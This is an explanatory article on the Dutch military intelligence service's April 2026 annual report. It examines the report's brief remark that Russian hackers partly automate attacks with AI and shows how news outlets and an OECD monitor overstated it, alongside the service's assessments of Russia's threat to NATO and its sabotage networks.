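# The Dutch military intelligence warning of April 2026 about Russia's use of AI in cyberattacks

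## Who is the MIVD, and what is its annual report for?

The Military Intelligence and Security Service (Militaire Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst, MIVD) is the intelligence service of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Each year it publishes a report on its work. The *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), which covers 2025, came out on 21 April 2026. In it the service warned that Russia's capacity for cyberattacks is growing and that Russian hackers can attack at a high pace, partly because they can automate some of the work, including with artificial intelligence (AI). The warning takes up three sentences of the 48-page report, and how to read it depends a good deal on who wrote it and under what rules.

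The Netherlands also has a civilian service, the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), which answers to the minister of the interior, while the MIVD answers to the minister of defence. Parliament divided the work between them in the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 (Wiv 2017). *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet* (Eerste Kamer, 2017), the text that the lower house sent to the Senate, gives the AIVD the first task of investigating people and organisations when there are serious grounds for suspecting that they endanger the democratic legal order, national security or other weighty interests of the state. The MIVD's first task is to study the strength and armed forces of other countries, so that the Netherlands can build and use its own forces well. The MIVD must also investigate activities meant to harm the security or readiness of the Dutch armed forces. Its general brief to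 study other countries covers only subjects of military relevance, a limit that the AIVD does not have.

The MIVD covers matters such as the size of the Russian army, while the AIVD covers threats such as violent groups with no tie to the armed forces. A Russian hacking group that reads a ministry's mail and then targets an arms supplier concerns both, so the two services often investigate such groups together and publish the results under both names. Neither service has the power to investigate crimes. When they found that a minor was mapping the computer networks of embassies in The Hague at the request of a self-declared pro-Russian hacktivist group, the MIVD sent an official notice and the police made the arrests.

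A military intelligence service investigates hackers because some of them serve in the foreign armed forces it studies, and because its own country's armed forces depend on computer networks. The MIVD describes cyber units of the Chinese army, and in 2025 it found that several parts of one unit were competing to find flaws in the same type of network device. In its annual report for 2017, the MIVD wrote that digitalisation could make military operations much more effective but also left the Dutch armed forces more exposed. That year it traced targets of digital espionage in the defence organisation and the defence industry, and warned them or helped them clean their networks.

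According to the MIVD, the Russian army has used information from cyber operations during its operations in Ukraine, such as Ukrainian troop movements and the locations of soldiers. The Netherlands can be a target even when it is not at war. In written answers to members of parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the defence minister cited a 2018 case as proof that military cyber threats can occur on Dutch soil. In that case, Russian military intelligence officers tried to hack the network of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, from close by before the MIVD stopped them.

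### Permission and oversight

The MIVD itself hacks and eavesdrops to follow hackers. In 2025 it placed 4,916 taps, counting each phone tap, internet tap and microphone separately, so one target can account for several. Two independent bodies check how it uses such powers.

One of them, the TIB (Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden, a committee that reviews the use of powers), acts before the service uses its most intrusive powers. The minister must first give permission, and the TIB then examines whether that permission is lawful. Its verdict is binding, so an operation cannot go ahead if the TIB finds the permission unlawful.

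The other body, the CTIVD (Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten), oversees both services during and after operations. According to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the committee's investigators have direct access to the services' systems, and staff must answer their questions, under oath if necessary. The committee also handles complaints and publishes what it can. It takes secret findings to the ministers and to a closed committee of the lower house that the Dutch call the *commissie Stiekem*, roughly the "sneaky committee".

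For example, in a 2025 case, the CTIVD examined how both services had dealt with two people suspected of leaking state secrets that they handled for the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security. It found three breaches of the law by the AIVD and none by the MIVD, but it criticized the MIVD for carelessness, including sharing information with the coordinator's office when the need was unclear.

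The CTIVD judges whether the services act lawfully. It expressly leaves the effectiveness of their work for others to judge, including the ministers, parliament and the Netherlands Court of Audit. A CTIVD finding that an operation was lawful therefore does not show whether the MIVD drew the right conclusions from it.

Cyber work put this system under strain. In a letter of 11 December 2025, the TIB (2025) recalled that both services had found the Wiv 2017 a hindrance and had argued that they needed a temporary act to stay fast and agile, especially in the cyber domain. They got one in 2024. The *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma*, published in the Staatsblad (2024), the official gazette, gives both services the task of investigating countries that run an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands or its interests.

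In those investigations, the head of the service, instead of the minister, can approve the first scouting of a computer system, and the TIB does not review the decision in advance. Permission to break into a target's computer also covers any other machine the target starts using in its place or alongside it. Hackers often switch servers, and the service no longer has to restart the procedure each time they do.

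In exchange, the CTIVD gained the power to halt some of these operations and order the destruction of the data they collected. The minister can appeal TIB or CTIVD rulings to the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. The MIVD has used that route to settle a dispute with the TIB.

The act formally took full effect on 1 July 2024. However, because of problems with its accommodation, the CTIVD could carry out its binding role more or less in full only from October 2025, so the services could not apply the whole act for most of the year that the annual report covers. The act lapses on 1 July 2028, and the government is preparing a revised Wiv to replace it.

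### The public annual report

Article 12 of the Wiv 2017 requires the two ministers to report publicly to both houses of parliament, before 1 May each year, on how the services carried out their tasks in the previous calendar year. The annual report must give a full overview of the subjects each service concentrated on that year and those it will concentrate on in the current year. It must leave out anything that would reveal the means a service used in a particular case, its secret sources or the current state of its knowledge. A minister may share such details with parliament in confidence.

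The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, sent the MIVD's report to the lower house on 21 April with a two-sentence covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026). She wrote to the Senate the same day in almost the same words. The AIVD's report is a separate document, but it is easily confused with the MIVD's because the interior minister, Heerma, submitted it only two days later, with *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026).

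Parliament also receives papers that the public never sees, such as the MIVD's full plan for 2026. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2025) outlined the plan for the lower house, while the full text, a state secret, went to the closed committee.

The public report has a foreword by the MIVD's director, Vice-Admiral Peter Reesink, and four chapters. The first chapter is by far the longest and contains nearly everything about threats. It is organised partly by region (Russia, China, the Middle East, the Caribbean) and partly by theme, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction, espionage and extremism aimed at the armed forces, and the security of government networks. The second chapter covers the law and compliance, the third covers the organisation, and the fourth contains figures.

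The report discusses Russia first and gives it more space than any other country, from page 7 to page 13. That is about a seventh of the pages but a larger share of the text, since many pages have no text. Russia also appears elsewhere, for instance in passages on chemical weapons in Ukraine and military influence in Africa. Russian cyber operations take up about one page (page 12), and the remark about AI is in the middle of that page.

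Most of the report gives findings and judgements without the evidence behind them. For example, the MIVD states that China is now probably equal to the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. It points to a 2024 reorganisation of the Chinese army's cyber units, but gives no measure of capability and no comparison that a reader could repeat. The report uses "probably" and "very probably" throughout, but its short reading guide does not define them. Of the 14 footnotes, several explain a term and six link to published documents, such as a NATO strategy on commercial space or a joint advisory on Chinese hackers. The page about Russian cyber operations has one such link, to Dutch advice on phishing through Signal and WhatsApp. An outsider can therefore check the phishing episode in some detail, but can hardly check most of the others.

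### Basic terms

The MIVD usually calls a Russian hacking group a "cyber actor". The term covers any group that carries out digital attacks, whether it belongs to a state, has a state's support or acts independently. The MIVD's category of Russian cyber actors includes groups with direct ties to the intelligence services and pro-Russian attackers who are less closely tied to the government but still have its support. The term also applies to SALT TYPHOON, a Chinese group that broke into the routers of smaller Dutch hosting providers.

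Such a group may engage in espionage or sabotage. Cyber espionage is breaking into systems or accounts to obtain information, as when Russian hackers try to enter Dutch government systems to learn about support for Ukraine. Cyber sabotage is a digital attack meant to disrupt or damage a system or a service that depends on it, such as an attack to cut the power in a Ukrainian city. The MIVD names Ukraine's energy sector as one of the main Russian targets. Defenders can struggle to tell espionage from sabotage for a long time, because a saboteur, like a spy, usually has to get in first and stay unnoticed.

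One way to gain access to a system is spearphishing, which means sending a deceptive message to a particular person or small group to obtain information or access. In an attack on the Dutch embassy in Seoul, a North Korean group posed as government staff and used a fake Dutch foreign ministry e-mail account. Spearphishing takes more work than ordinary phishing, which is sent out indiscriminately, because the attacker needs to know something about the recipient.

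Attackers can also get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware. Specialists call it a zero-day if the maker does not yet know of the flaw or has not yet fixed it. In the summer of 2025, attackers used unknown flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which many organisations use to give staff remote access. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service was among the victims.

Attribution is the judgement that a particular group or state was behind an attack. In May 2025 the MIVD and AIVD publicly attributed the theft of Dutch police staff's work-related contact details to a Russian cyber actor previously unknown to the public, which they named LAUNDRY BEAR. Attribution seldom rests on one decisive clue, and governments do not always publish their conclusions even when they are confident.

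Much of this activity falls in what the MIVD calls the grey zone, which covers hostile acts by a state that stop short of open military conflict. For example, a Russian service might recruit someone online, through a chain of intermediaries, to damage a supply depot in Europe. The intermediaries make it easier for Russia to hide its role, and a single damaged depot is unlikely to start a war.

The MIVD mentions automation and AI in a single sentence. The two overlap, but they are different. Automation means having software carry out steps that a person would otherwise do by hand, and hackers were doing it long before the current generation of AI. A short script that tries the same ten passwords on ten thousand accounts is automation without AI. In an AI-assisted attack, people direct an AI model that does some of the work, such as writing a convincing message in fluent Dutch for a hacker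 who does not know the language, or writing the password script for one who cannot program.

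## What did the report say about AI, and what did the coverage add?

The passage about AI stands on page 12, between a text box on LAUNDRY BEAR and a paragraph on how the Russian army uses stolen information in Ukraine. In the first sentence the MIVD observes that Russian capabilities for carrying out cyberattacks are growing. In the second it writes that Russian actors can carry out their cyberattacks at a high pace. The third sentence gives a reason for the pace. In close translation it begins "This is partly because they can partly automate their attacks" and ends "also by means of artificial intelligence". (The Dutch has a misprint at that point, *kunstmatige intelligente*, roughly "artificial intelligent", which recurs on page 40.)

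The two uses of "partly" in the English translate different Dutch words. The first, *mede*, means that automation is one reason for the high pace. The MIVD does not list the other reasons, but earlier on the page it notes that the number of different Russian cyber actors is rising, and more groups would produce more attacks even without automation. The second, *deels*, means that software carries out some steps of the attacks and people do the rest, so the passage does not support the idea that an AI system runs whole attacks on its own. *Ook* ("also") indicates that AI is one of several means of automation. The others presumably include the ordinary scripts that hackers have used for decades.

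AI accounts for some of the automation, which covers some of the work and so explains some of the pace. The MIVD does not say how large any of these shares is, so the passage would be accurate whether AI saves Russian hackers most of their time or very little of it.

The word "this" refers to the pace, so the MIVD gives AI as part of the reason Russian hackers are fast, not as the reason their capabilities are growing. It calls the pace "high", not "higher", and gives no earlier year for comparison. Both sentences use the verb *kunnen* ("can"), so they describe what Russian hackers are able to do. The MIVD names no group that has used AI, no AI model and no attack that involved AI. It also doesn't connect AI with any of the operations it describes on the same page, such as LAUNDRY BEAR's theft of police contact details or the attempts to get into officials' Signal and WhatsApp accounts.

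The passage is vague, but the MIVD does not qualify it with "probably", the word it uses when it puts China level with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

### AI elsewhere in the MIVD's reports

AI comes up on five other pages of the report, usually as a technology whose main effects lie ahead. On page 7, the MIVD says the world is on the eve of a technological revolution involving AI, quantum computing and bioscience, and that nobody can yet foresee the consequences. On page 8, it says a new nuclear arms race will be harder to restrain than the Cold War one, partly because of the possible effects of AI and quantum computing on nuclear decision-making. On page 17, it lists AI among the military advantages that China wants to develop.

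The mention of AI closest in subject to the cyber passage is on page 38, where the MIVD writes that foreign and domestic threats are increasingly entangled and that the rapid rise of technologies such as AI makes this worse. It does not single out Russia or hacking. The remaining mentions, on pages 38 and 40, are about the service's own work. It is setting up its first internal AI applications on top of a central data catalogue and speeding up its adoption of the defence ministry's strategy for data science and AI.

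Russia is the only country whose cyberattacks the MIVD links to AI. The report's separate passages on Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers do not mention it. The MIVD attributes China's progress to the reorganisation of the army's cyber units and to the companies and research institutes that help Chinese hackers. The report gives Russia's use of AI little prominence. In his foreword, the director, Reesink, lists cyberattacks among Russia's methods but does not mention AI. The MIVD may regard AI as a minor factor, or it may know a good deal more and have withheld it, since the law forbids it to reveal the current state of its knowledge in a public report.

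A year earlier, the MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2024* (2025) stated that Russia was taking advanced steps to make AI usable in digital influence operations. The remark follows an account of a pro-Russian social media campaign that the MIVD had helped the American government disrupt. The pages on Russian cyber espionage and sabotage (12 to 14) did not link AI to any attack. The report did describe a growing number of Russian cyber actors and growing technical skill among the groups that the Russian state supports. The April 2026 warning therefore repeated an earlier finding that Russian capabilities were growing, and added that Russia was using AI in the attacks themselves.

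Press coverage went further than the MIVD's annual report in 2025 as well. Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, drew on a news agency report and said that, according to the MIVD, Russian influence campaigns increasingly used AI to amplify pro-Kremlin narratives. The annual report said Russia was still working to make the technology usable. Reesink also spoke to reporters about the report and may have told them more than it contained.

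### From the report to Politico's article

In April 2026, *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount* (Deutsch, 2026), a Reuters article, opened with the MIVD's call for Europe to take more responsibility for its own security. Politico concentrated on AI, and outlets in several countries repeated its account. One of the fullest summaries of the Politico article is *Rusia își intensifică atacurile cibernetice în Europa cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale*, in the Romanian daily Adevărul. It combines a quotation from the MIVD with background on AI and hacking, and much of the later confusion comes from readers and editors not distinguishing between the two.

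| Claim | MIVD, report on 2025 | Politico's article as relayed by Adevărul |
|---|---|---|
| Russian capabilities are growing | Yes, for carrying out cyberattacks | Quoted from the MIVD |
| Russian actors can attack at a high pace, partly through automation, also with AI | Yes | Quoted from the MIVD |
| The threat will grow | Not in connection with AI | Credited to the MIVD |
| AI cuts hours of manual work to seconds | No | General statement about hackers |
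| AI allows attacks on more targets at once | No | General statement about hackers |
| AI produces very convincing phishing e-mails | Phishing, but without AI | General statement about generative AI |
| AI can clone voices and make deepfake videos | No | General statement about generative AI |
| Experts worry about Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic | No | Credited to experts |
| Defenders use AI to spot suspicious behaviour on networks | No | General statement about security specialists |

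The quotation itself is sound. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media quotes the same words in English in *AI-Enhanced Cyberattacks From Russia Pose Growing Threat to Europe, Dutch Intelligence Says*, keeping "partly", "partially" and "including". Its only omission is in the opening sentence, which it shortens to "Russian capabilities are growing", although the MIVD specified capabilities for carrying out cyberattacks. Adevărul's quotation omits the same detail.

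The claim that AI cuts hours of manual work to a few seconds most likely began as an explanation added by Politico's journalists. In Adevărul it comes after the paragraphs on Mythos, in a sentence about hackers in general, which adds that AI lets them attack more targets at once. The sentence cites no expert, study or measurement, and it does not mention Russia or the MIVD. Two Ukrainian outlets that name Politico as their source make the same comparison, while UNITED24 Media, which quotes the annual report without crediting Politico, does not. The MIVD's 48-page report gives no figure for the time AI saves an attacker, so it is not evidence for a speed-up of that size, whether or not AI can achieve one on some tasks.

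The closest thing to such a figure in the MIVD's recent annual reports concerns China. In its report on 2024, the MIVD wrote that Chinese hackers often exploited software flaws within a few hours or days of their publication. It did not attribute this speed to AI.

The two Ukrainian summaries presented background as part of the findings. LB.ua begins a paragraph with the MIVD's report of partial automation and continues without a break to the claim that work that once took hackers hours now takes seconds. A reader would naturally attribute the whole paragraph to the MIVD. LB.ua also calls Russia's active adoption of AI the main factor in the growing threat, whereas the MIVD described AI as one means of automation and automation as one reason for the pace of the attacks.

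iPress.ua's *Politico*, a summary whose headline opens with the name of its source, goes a step further. It puts the comparison inside its account of what the MIVD document contains, and it changes what takes seconds. In Adevărul it was certain processes that had required manual work. In iPress.ua it is the preparation of attacks as a whole. A tool that writes a script in seconds would fit the first description and fall well short of the second, because preparing an attack also includes choosing a target, studying it and finding a way in.

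The coverage made similar changes to the claims about phishing, cloned voices and deepfakes, although the MIVD does discuss phishing. The MIVD describes Russian hackers' methods as ranging from "relatively simple" spearphishing to advanced malware. It explains in a footnote that attackers may contact victims by e-mail, telephone or other channels, but it does not mention cloned voices or say that AI has made Russian messages more convincing.

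### What the MIVD did forecast

Adevărul and UNITED24 Media both wrote that the MIVD expected the threat to increase. In the report's passage on AI, the only verb of growth, *groeien* ("to grow"), is in the present tense and describes Russia's current capabilities. The MIVD makes forecasts about cyberattacks elsewhere in the report, but it doesn't link any of them to AI.

Ukraine is still the first priority for Russian cyber sabotage, the MIVD writes on page 12, but that may change when the war ends. Russian cyber actors may then use their capabilities more widely against NATO and EU countries, including the Netherlands, though the MIVD calls this possible, not likely. The shift would happen because hackers now busy with Ukraine had time for other targets, not because their tools had improved.

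On page 16, the MIVD makes a firmer prediction. It expects the number of campaigns that exploit vulnerabilities to increase further in 2026, including those that exploit flaws in edge devices, the routers, firewalls and remote-access systems that connect an organisation's network to the internet. The sentence names no country, but it would be a mistake to cite it as a forecast about Russia, because it appears in a text box in the China chapter. The rest of the box is about Chinese hackers and the Chinese companies and institutes that supply them with specialist knowledge.

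On page 28, the MIVD says that the number of countries with an offensive cyber programme remained high in 2025. It expects these countries to become more professional by investing in their own capabilities and buying tools on the market. It gives the example of advanced commercial spyware, which lets a country get into many devices and watch what their users do.

A reader could fairly conclude from these passages together that the MIVD expects more trouble from state hackers. Journalists may have condensed them into one phrase, or drawn on what Reesink said at the publication. Reesink writes in his foreword that the threat is growing, but he is describing a world in which international rules are losing force and power counts for more. The MIVD does not predict in any of these passages that AI will increase the threat from Russian hackers, although a reader of the coverage would think it did.

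The MIVD did sign a forecast about AI five months later, on 24 September 2026, when it and six other Dutch bodies stated that AI will increase the number, scale and complexity of cyberattacks. The statement is available in English as NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats* and in Dutch as AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026). *Holandia / służby specjalne* (2026), a report on the statement in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, adds that the signatories described AI-written malware, more realistic phishing messages and automated attack techniques, and considered readily available tools sufficient for all of this. Some of what the press attributed to the MIVD in April is therefore close to what the MIVD said in September. But the September statement was about AI and cyberattacks in general, and it doesn't show what the MIVD had concluded about Russia in the spring. In Nasz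 Dziennik's account, the people using AI were cybercriminals.

### How the claim grew in later retellings

The clearest error is in an article on the Italian trade site Cybersecitalia. *AI, l’intelligence olandese* attributes to the annual report a quotation saying that Russia is using AI to multiply cyberattacks against Europe and that the threat level will rise. The MIVD wrote no such sentence. The article then quotes the real passage on pace and automation but leaves out the clause about AI that follows, which makes a more modest claim.

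Jurnalul, another Romanian newspaper, presents the passage as a change in Russian methods under the headline *Rusia a trecut la atacuri bazate pe AI, împotriva Europei* ("Russia has moved to AI-based attacks, against Europe"). According to its account of the Dutch assessment, Russian state-controlled hackers no longer rely only on individual operations prepared by hand and now try to run attacks automatically, faster and on a larger scale. The MIVD does not describe such a change or how Russian hackers worked before, and its remark is not limited to state-controlled hackers.

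Jurnalul then adds details that are not in the annual report. It says AI can quickly test thousands of ways into a system, write more believable messages and help launch simultaneous attacks on several institutions. It also says programs now look for weak points and try to exploit them without constant human intervention, whereas such operations once took time and large teams. Some of this may well be true of AI in general, but it comes straight after "according to the assessment by the Dutch service", and the text doesn't show where the assessment ends.

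The newspaper also says that other sources confirm the Dutch warning. It points to analyses cited by Reuters and to positions of the Council of the European Union, according to which attacks attributed to Russian groups have become more frequent in recent years. This increase confirms that Russia is a growing cyber threat to Europe, but it doesn't show whether AI played a role. More hackers, more money or a political decision to attack more often could equally explain it.

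The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also included the warning in its monitor, which collects news of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor classifies the warning as an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system has led to harm, rather than a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The entry, *Russian AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate Against Europe* (2026), includes a summary labelled as AI-generated, which says the MIVD warned that Russia is "increasingly" using AI to automate and accelerate attacks on European institutions. The summary adds that ongoing attacks have already affected critical infrastructure across Europe.

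Russian attacks on infrastructure have occurred. In its report on 2024, the MIVD wrote that groups with Russian state support had carried out cyber sabotage against vital infrastructure in Western countries, with limited effect. It also wrote that one such group had attacked the digital control system of a public facility in the Netherlands. It did not connect either finding with AI. The OECD summary puts the attacks beside the remark about AI, leaving readers to assume that one caused the other.

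The monitor's explanation of its label, also AI-generated, has the same weakness. It calls the role of AI in the harm "direct and pivotal", and supports this with the convincing phishing and deepfakes that Adevărul's version gives as general background. Its first sentence refers to "the article", so the system was classifying a news story, not the annual report. It also describes the attacks as causing disruption or having the potential to cause it, although that difference separates an incident from a hazard. The OECD warns on the page that nobody should report the monitor's contents as its official view. Still, a researcher counting incidents in the database would include this one as a case of harm from AI. The MIVD described an ability but named no resulting harm, which fits the definition of a hazard better.

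## What wider Russian threat does the report describe?

The three sentences on AI appear in a chapter that describes hacking as one of several ways Russia puts pressure on Europe. The MIVD calls Russia the greatest and most direct threat to peace and stability on the continent. It sees the war in Ukraine, now in its fifth year, as part of a long Russian effort to change how European security is organised and to make Russia one of the world's great powers. According to the MIVD, the Russian leadership regards the war as a matter of survival and sees liberal democracy as a danger to its hold on power. The service therefore treats cyberattacks, espionage, sabotage and preparations for a larger war as parts of one confrontation.

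### Could Russia attack NATO?

The MIVD considers a military conflict between Russia and NATO conceivable, but it virtually rules out a conventional war with the alliance while Russia is fighting in Ukraine. It judges that within a year of that fighting ending, Russia could, in the circumstances most favourable to it, generate enough combat power to start a regional conflict with NATO.

The judgement concerns what Russia could do if three conditions are met: the fighting stops, circumstances favour Russia, and the conflict remains regional. The press handled this passage more carefully than the one on AI. C4ISRNET's *Russia could be ready for NATO conflict year after Ukraine, Dutch warn* (2026), an article on an American defence news site, gave all three conditions in its first two paragraphs, although its headline omitted two of them.

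The MIVD writes that in such a conflict Russia would try to split NATO politically rather than defeat it militarily. It would do this by taking a limited amount of territory, if necessary under the threat of nuclear weapons. The idea depends on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. If Russian troops seized a strip of land from a member on the eastern border, and Moscow threatened to answer any attempt to retake it with a nuclear strike, each government would have to decide whether the strip was worth the risk. If some refused to fight, the others could no longer rely on the treaty, and Russia would have achieved its aim. The MIVD names the elements of this scenario but doesn't work it out in this detail.

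The MIVD also describes weapons that would make a nuclear threat more serious. In October 2025 Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. It has probably stationed the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, in Belarus. The MIVD considers missiles of that range highly destabilising in a crisis, partly because they leave little time for warning. Russia had already lowered its formal threshold for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. In *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* (2025), a joint assessment of threats from other states, the AIVD, the MIVD and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security judged that this did not mean Russia was more willing to use them. Russia may mainly have wanted to deter the West.

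### The losses and what Russia still lacks

The MIVD estimates that Russia has suffered about 1.2 million permanent losses since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, counting the dead, wounded and missing. It puts the number of Russian dead at more than half a million. It estimates Ukraine's permanent losses at about half a million, a figure that also includes more than the dead. The service does not explain how it arrived at these estimates or give a margin of error.

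Russia's total losses are higher, but the MIVD is worried about the trend. In 2025 the gap between the number of soldiers killed each day on the two sides narrowed because Ukrainian losses rose. Russia can replace the people it loses, while Ukraine hardly can.

Despite its losses, Russia has made its army larger and, in the MIVD's judgement, more effective than before the war. It has recruited and trained soldiers, produced heavy weapons and built up ammunition reserves. It is also investing in air defence, long-range weapons and, above all, drones and ways to stop them. Its troops have gained combat experience, which the army uses in its exercises. The MIVD does not know whether Russia can afford all this in the long term. It adds that continuing losses may limit the army's growth, so as long as Ukraine's defence holds, it delays the build-up of a Russian threat to NATO territory.

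Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked how an army with such losses could be ready for another conflict so soon. In written answers of 29 June 2026, the defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, replied that Russia still had large reserves of people and equipment and more capacity in numbers than in 2021. She said it lacked sufficient stocks of munitions, but was building them up ever faster by raising production. It also lacked suitable training, because its army had trained for the static war in Ukraine, whereas a war against NATO in Eastern Europe would be highly mobile.

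The minister was less clear about how long this would take. She wrote that Russia could build enough strength for a geographically limited war in "at least a year". In the next paragraph, she wrote that it could meet the two missing conditions "within a year" of the end of large-scale combat. A year is the minimum in the first statement and the maximum in the second. She did not reconcile them and declined to publish the underlying assumptions, so it is safer to read the year as a rough indication than as a deadline.

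The one-year estimate is for a limited war and starts only when the fighting in Ukraine ends. It often appears beside another date, 2030. In December 2024 the MIVD's director, Reesink, told the newspaper FD that Russia could be ready for an armed conflict with NATO before then, and the MIVD reprinted the remark in its report on 2024. The minister repeated the date in June 2026 and made clear that it referred to a large-scale conflict.

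### How the war estimate changed between publications

The Dutch services had already published the one-year estimate in the threat assessment of July 2025. In February 2026 the AIVD and MIVD gave a slightly sharper version in *Tussen vrede en oorlog* ("Between peace and war"), a joint publication on the war in Ukraine and the Russian threat in Europe.

| Date and source | Time after the fighting in Ukraine ends | Likelihood or intention |
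|---|---|---|
| July 2025, *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* | One year, in the circumstances best for Russia | A direct attack on NATO territory is unlikely |
| February 2026, AIVD and MIVD | Possibly less than a year, in the worst case | A limited operation is unlikely for now; ability does not imply intention |
| April 2026, MIVD | Within a year, in the circumstances best for Russia | War is virtually excluded while Russia fights in Ukraine |
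| June 2026, minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer | Both "at least a year" and "within a year" | No concrete intention at present |

The estimate hardly changed, but the services qualified it differently. In February the AIVD and MIVD stressed that Russia did not necessarily intend to attack and had less risky ways to weaken NATO. In its April annual report, the MIVD left both points out of its passage on war but kept the finding that Russia was already preparing for a possible conflict. Someone who read only the annual report would therefore be more alarmed than someone who read the joint February publication. In June the minister again said that Russia did not necessarily intend to attack.

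The defence ministry also used the scenario in a policy paper to argue for higher spending, particularly on drones and other unmanned weapons. According to the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda's *Dutch intelligence says Russia could launch limited operation against NATO member* (2026), the ministry presented the scenario as the worst case. The article's headline and opening sentence omit that qualification.

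According to the February publication, Russia might also use a limited war to force concessions on the European security order. Russia objects to the way NATO's military presence has moved towards its borders since 1997, and it refuses to discuss Ukrainian membership of the alliance.

### Sabotage since 2024

The minister expects Russia to avoid open war for now and keep operating in the grey zone. The MIVD sees a risk that these operations could still lead to war through unintended escalation that is hard to control. During the Cold War, working arms control agreements and regular contacts between the two sides reduced that risk. The service considers most of these restraints gone.

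In its report on 2024, the MIVD wrote that Russia was taking greater risks, with more brazen, aggressive or provocative and sometimes violent acts. Reesink told the broadcaster NOS at the time that the Netherlands increasingly faced states trying to disrupt and weaken its society, according to Dutch News' *Dutch military intelligence warns of growing Russian threats* (2025). The MIVD thought the sabotage was meant to slow deliveries to Ukraine, divide the West and test Western governments' responses. Russia seemed to be trying to cause as much disruption as it could without provoking a full military response.

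A year later the MIVD reported that sabotage in Europe that it could attribute to the Russian intelligence services had peaked, at least for the time being, in the summer of 2024 and then declined. It did not know why. Since the summer of 2025 it had seen a tentative rise in preparations for sabotage, which it took as a sign that Russia was keeping open the options of escalating and de-escalating. The MIVD gives no counts, so an outsider cannot tell how large either change was.

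The April report describes a cautious rise in preparations for sabotage, while a nearly identical passage in the February joint publication by the AIVD and MIVD describes a cautious rise in sabotage activities. The difference matters because someone who photographs a railway yard for a later attack has not yet damaged anything. The MIVD doesn't explain why it changed the wording. The April version is more cautious and doesn't support a claim that completed attacks were rising again.

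The services also changed their forecast. In *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* they expected acts of sabotage to keep increasing because they stay below the threshold of Article 5. By February 2026 the AIVD and MIVD expected the wider Russian campaign, including cyberattacks and covert influence, to come in waves and to continue even after a ceasefire in Ukraine. They also thought Russia was likely to carry out operations with more impact as it gained experience and technical capability.

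The AIVD and MIVD count a series of parcels sent to addresses in Europe and North America in the summer of 2024 among the most advanced and risky operations so far. Some parcels were tests, while others contained incendiary devices, and several caught fire in the sorting centres of commercial postal companies. The services established that Russian intelligence was involved. Other operations were simpler. In November 2025 someone damaged a railway line between Warsaw and Lublin that carries supplies towards Ukraine, and the Polish authorities blamed saboteurs directed by Russia. Russia also planned to kill at least one person, the head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, but the plot failed.

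The MIVD reports no physical sabotage incidents in the Netherlands, but it considers the country a potential target because of its substantial support for Ukraine and its role as a hub for transport and data. The Dutch services have found preparations for sabotage on Dutch soil, and some of the test parcels of 2024 were sent from the Netherlands. Those parcels contained nothing flammable. The services think the sender was probably helping to map postal routes and delivery times for sabotage attacks elsewhere.

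Most reports of sabotage are harder to assess. The AIVD and MIVD warn that the press sometimes attributes incidents to Russia on suspicion alone, or does not distinguish planned sabotage from sabotage that was carried out. They argue that this can help Russia by giving the impression that it can strike anywhere in Europe at any time.

### How layered networks hide Russia's role

Before 2022, Russian intelligence officers in Europe often worked under diplomatic cover. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western countries expelled hundreds of them, and stricter visa rules in the Schengen area made it harder to send replacements. The Russian services adapted by relying more on what the MIVD calls layered networks of coordinators, facilitators and low-level agents.

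An operation begins when a Russian service wants something done, such as a fire at a company that supplies Ukraine. The service works through coordinators and facilitators rather than directly with the person who lights the fire. The MIVD does not define these two roles. Judging by their names, coordinators probably plan and distribute the work, and facilitators arrange practical matters such as money, materials or contacts.

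The network then finds low-level agents to carry out the job, through messaging apps such as Telegram or through personal contacts, according to the AIVD and MIVD. Many of the agents want to earn money quickly, some are minors, and several had a criminal record. Few seem to act out of sympathy for Russia, and most do not appear to know that they are working for it.

The agent receives a limited task, such as collecting information, spreading false news, scouting a possible target or carrying out a physical or digital attack, and may not learn what it is for. The person who sent the test parcels from the Netherlands had been recruited online and very probably knew neither the purpose of the shipment nor that Russia was behind it.

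The network often asks the agent for proof that the job is done, usually a video, before paying, so the people giving the orders don't have to be present. If the police arrest the agent, they may find little more than an account name and a payment. They still have to trace each link back to a Russian service, while Russia can deny any involvement.

A German case from 2024 shows how this can mislead the public. Vandals filled or covered parts of more than 270 cars with foam and put stickers with a political message on them. Suspicion first fell on environmental activists. *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* recounts that Der Spiegel then found that at least three men, from Germany, Serbia and Bosnia-Herzegovina, had done this for money from Russian intelligence. They received instructions through the messaging app Viber and had to send back proof. According to Der Spiegel, the main purpose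 was to stir up hatred of the German Greens.

Russia's low-level agents have little or no training and often little motivation, so they are more likely to fail or be caught. In February 2025 a Polish court sentenced a Ukrainian man to eight years in prison for arson and sabotage encouraged by Russia. Prosecutors said he had been recruited on Telegram and paid to set fire to a paint factory in Wrocław. The MIVD considers the use of such agents successful for Russia but doubts that it will replace older methods, which are proven and more secure. It therefore warns Western services not to let sabotage distract them from other Russian activity.

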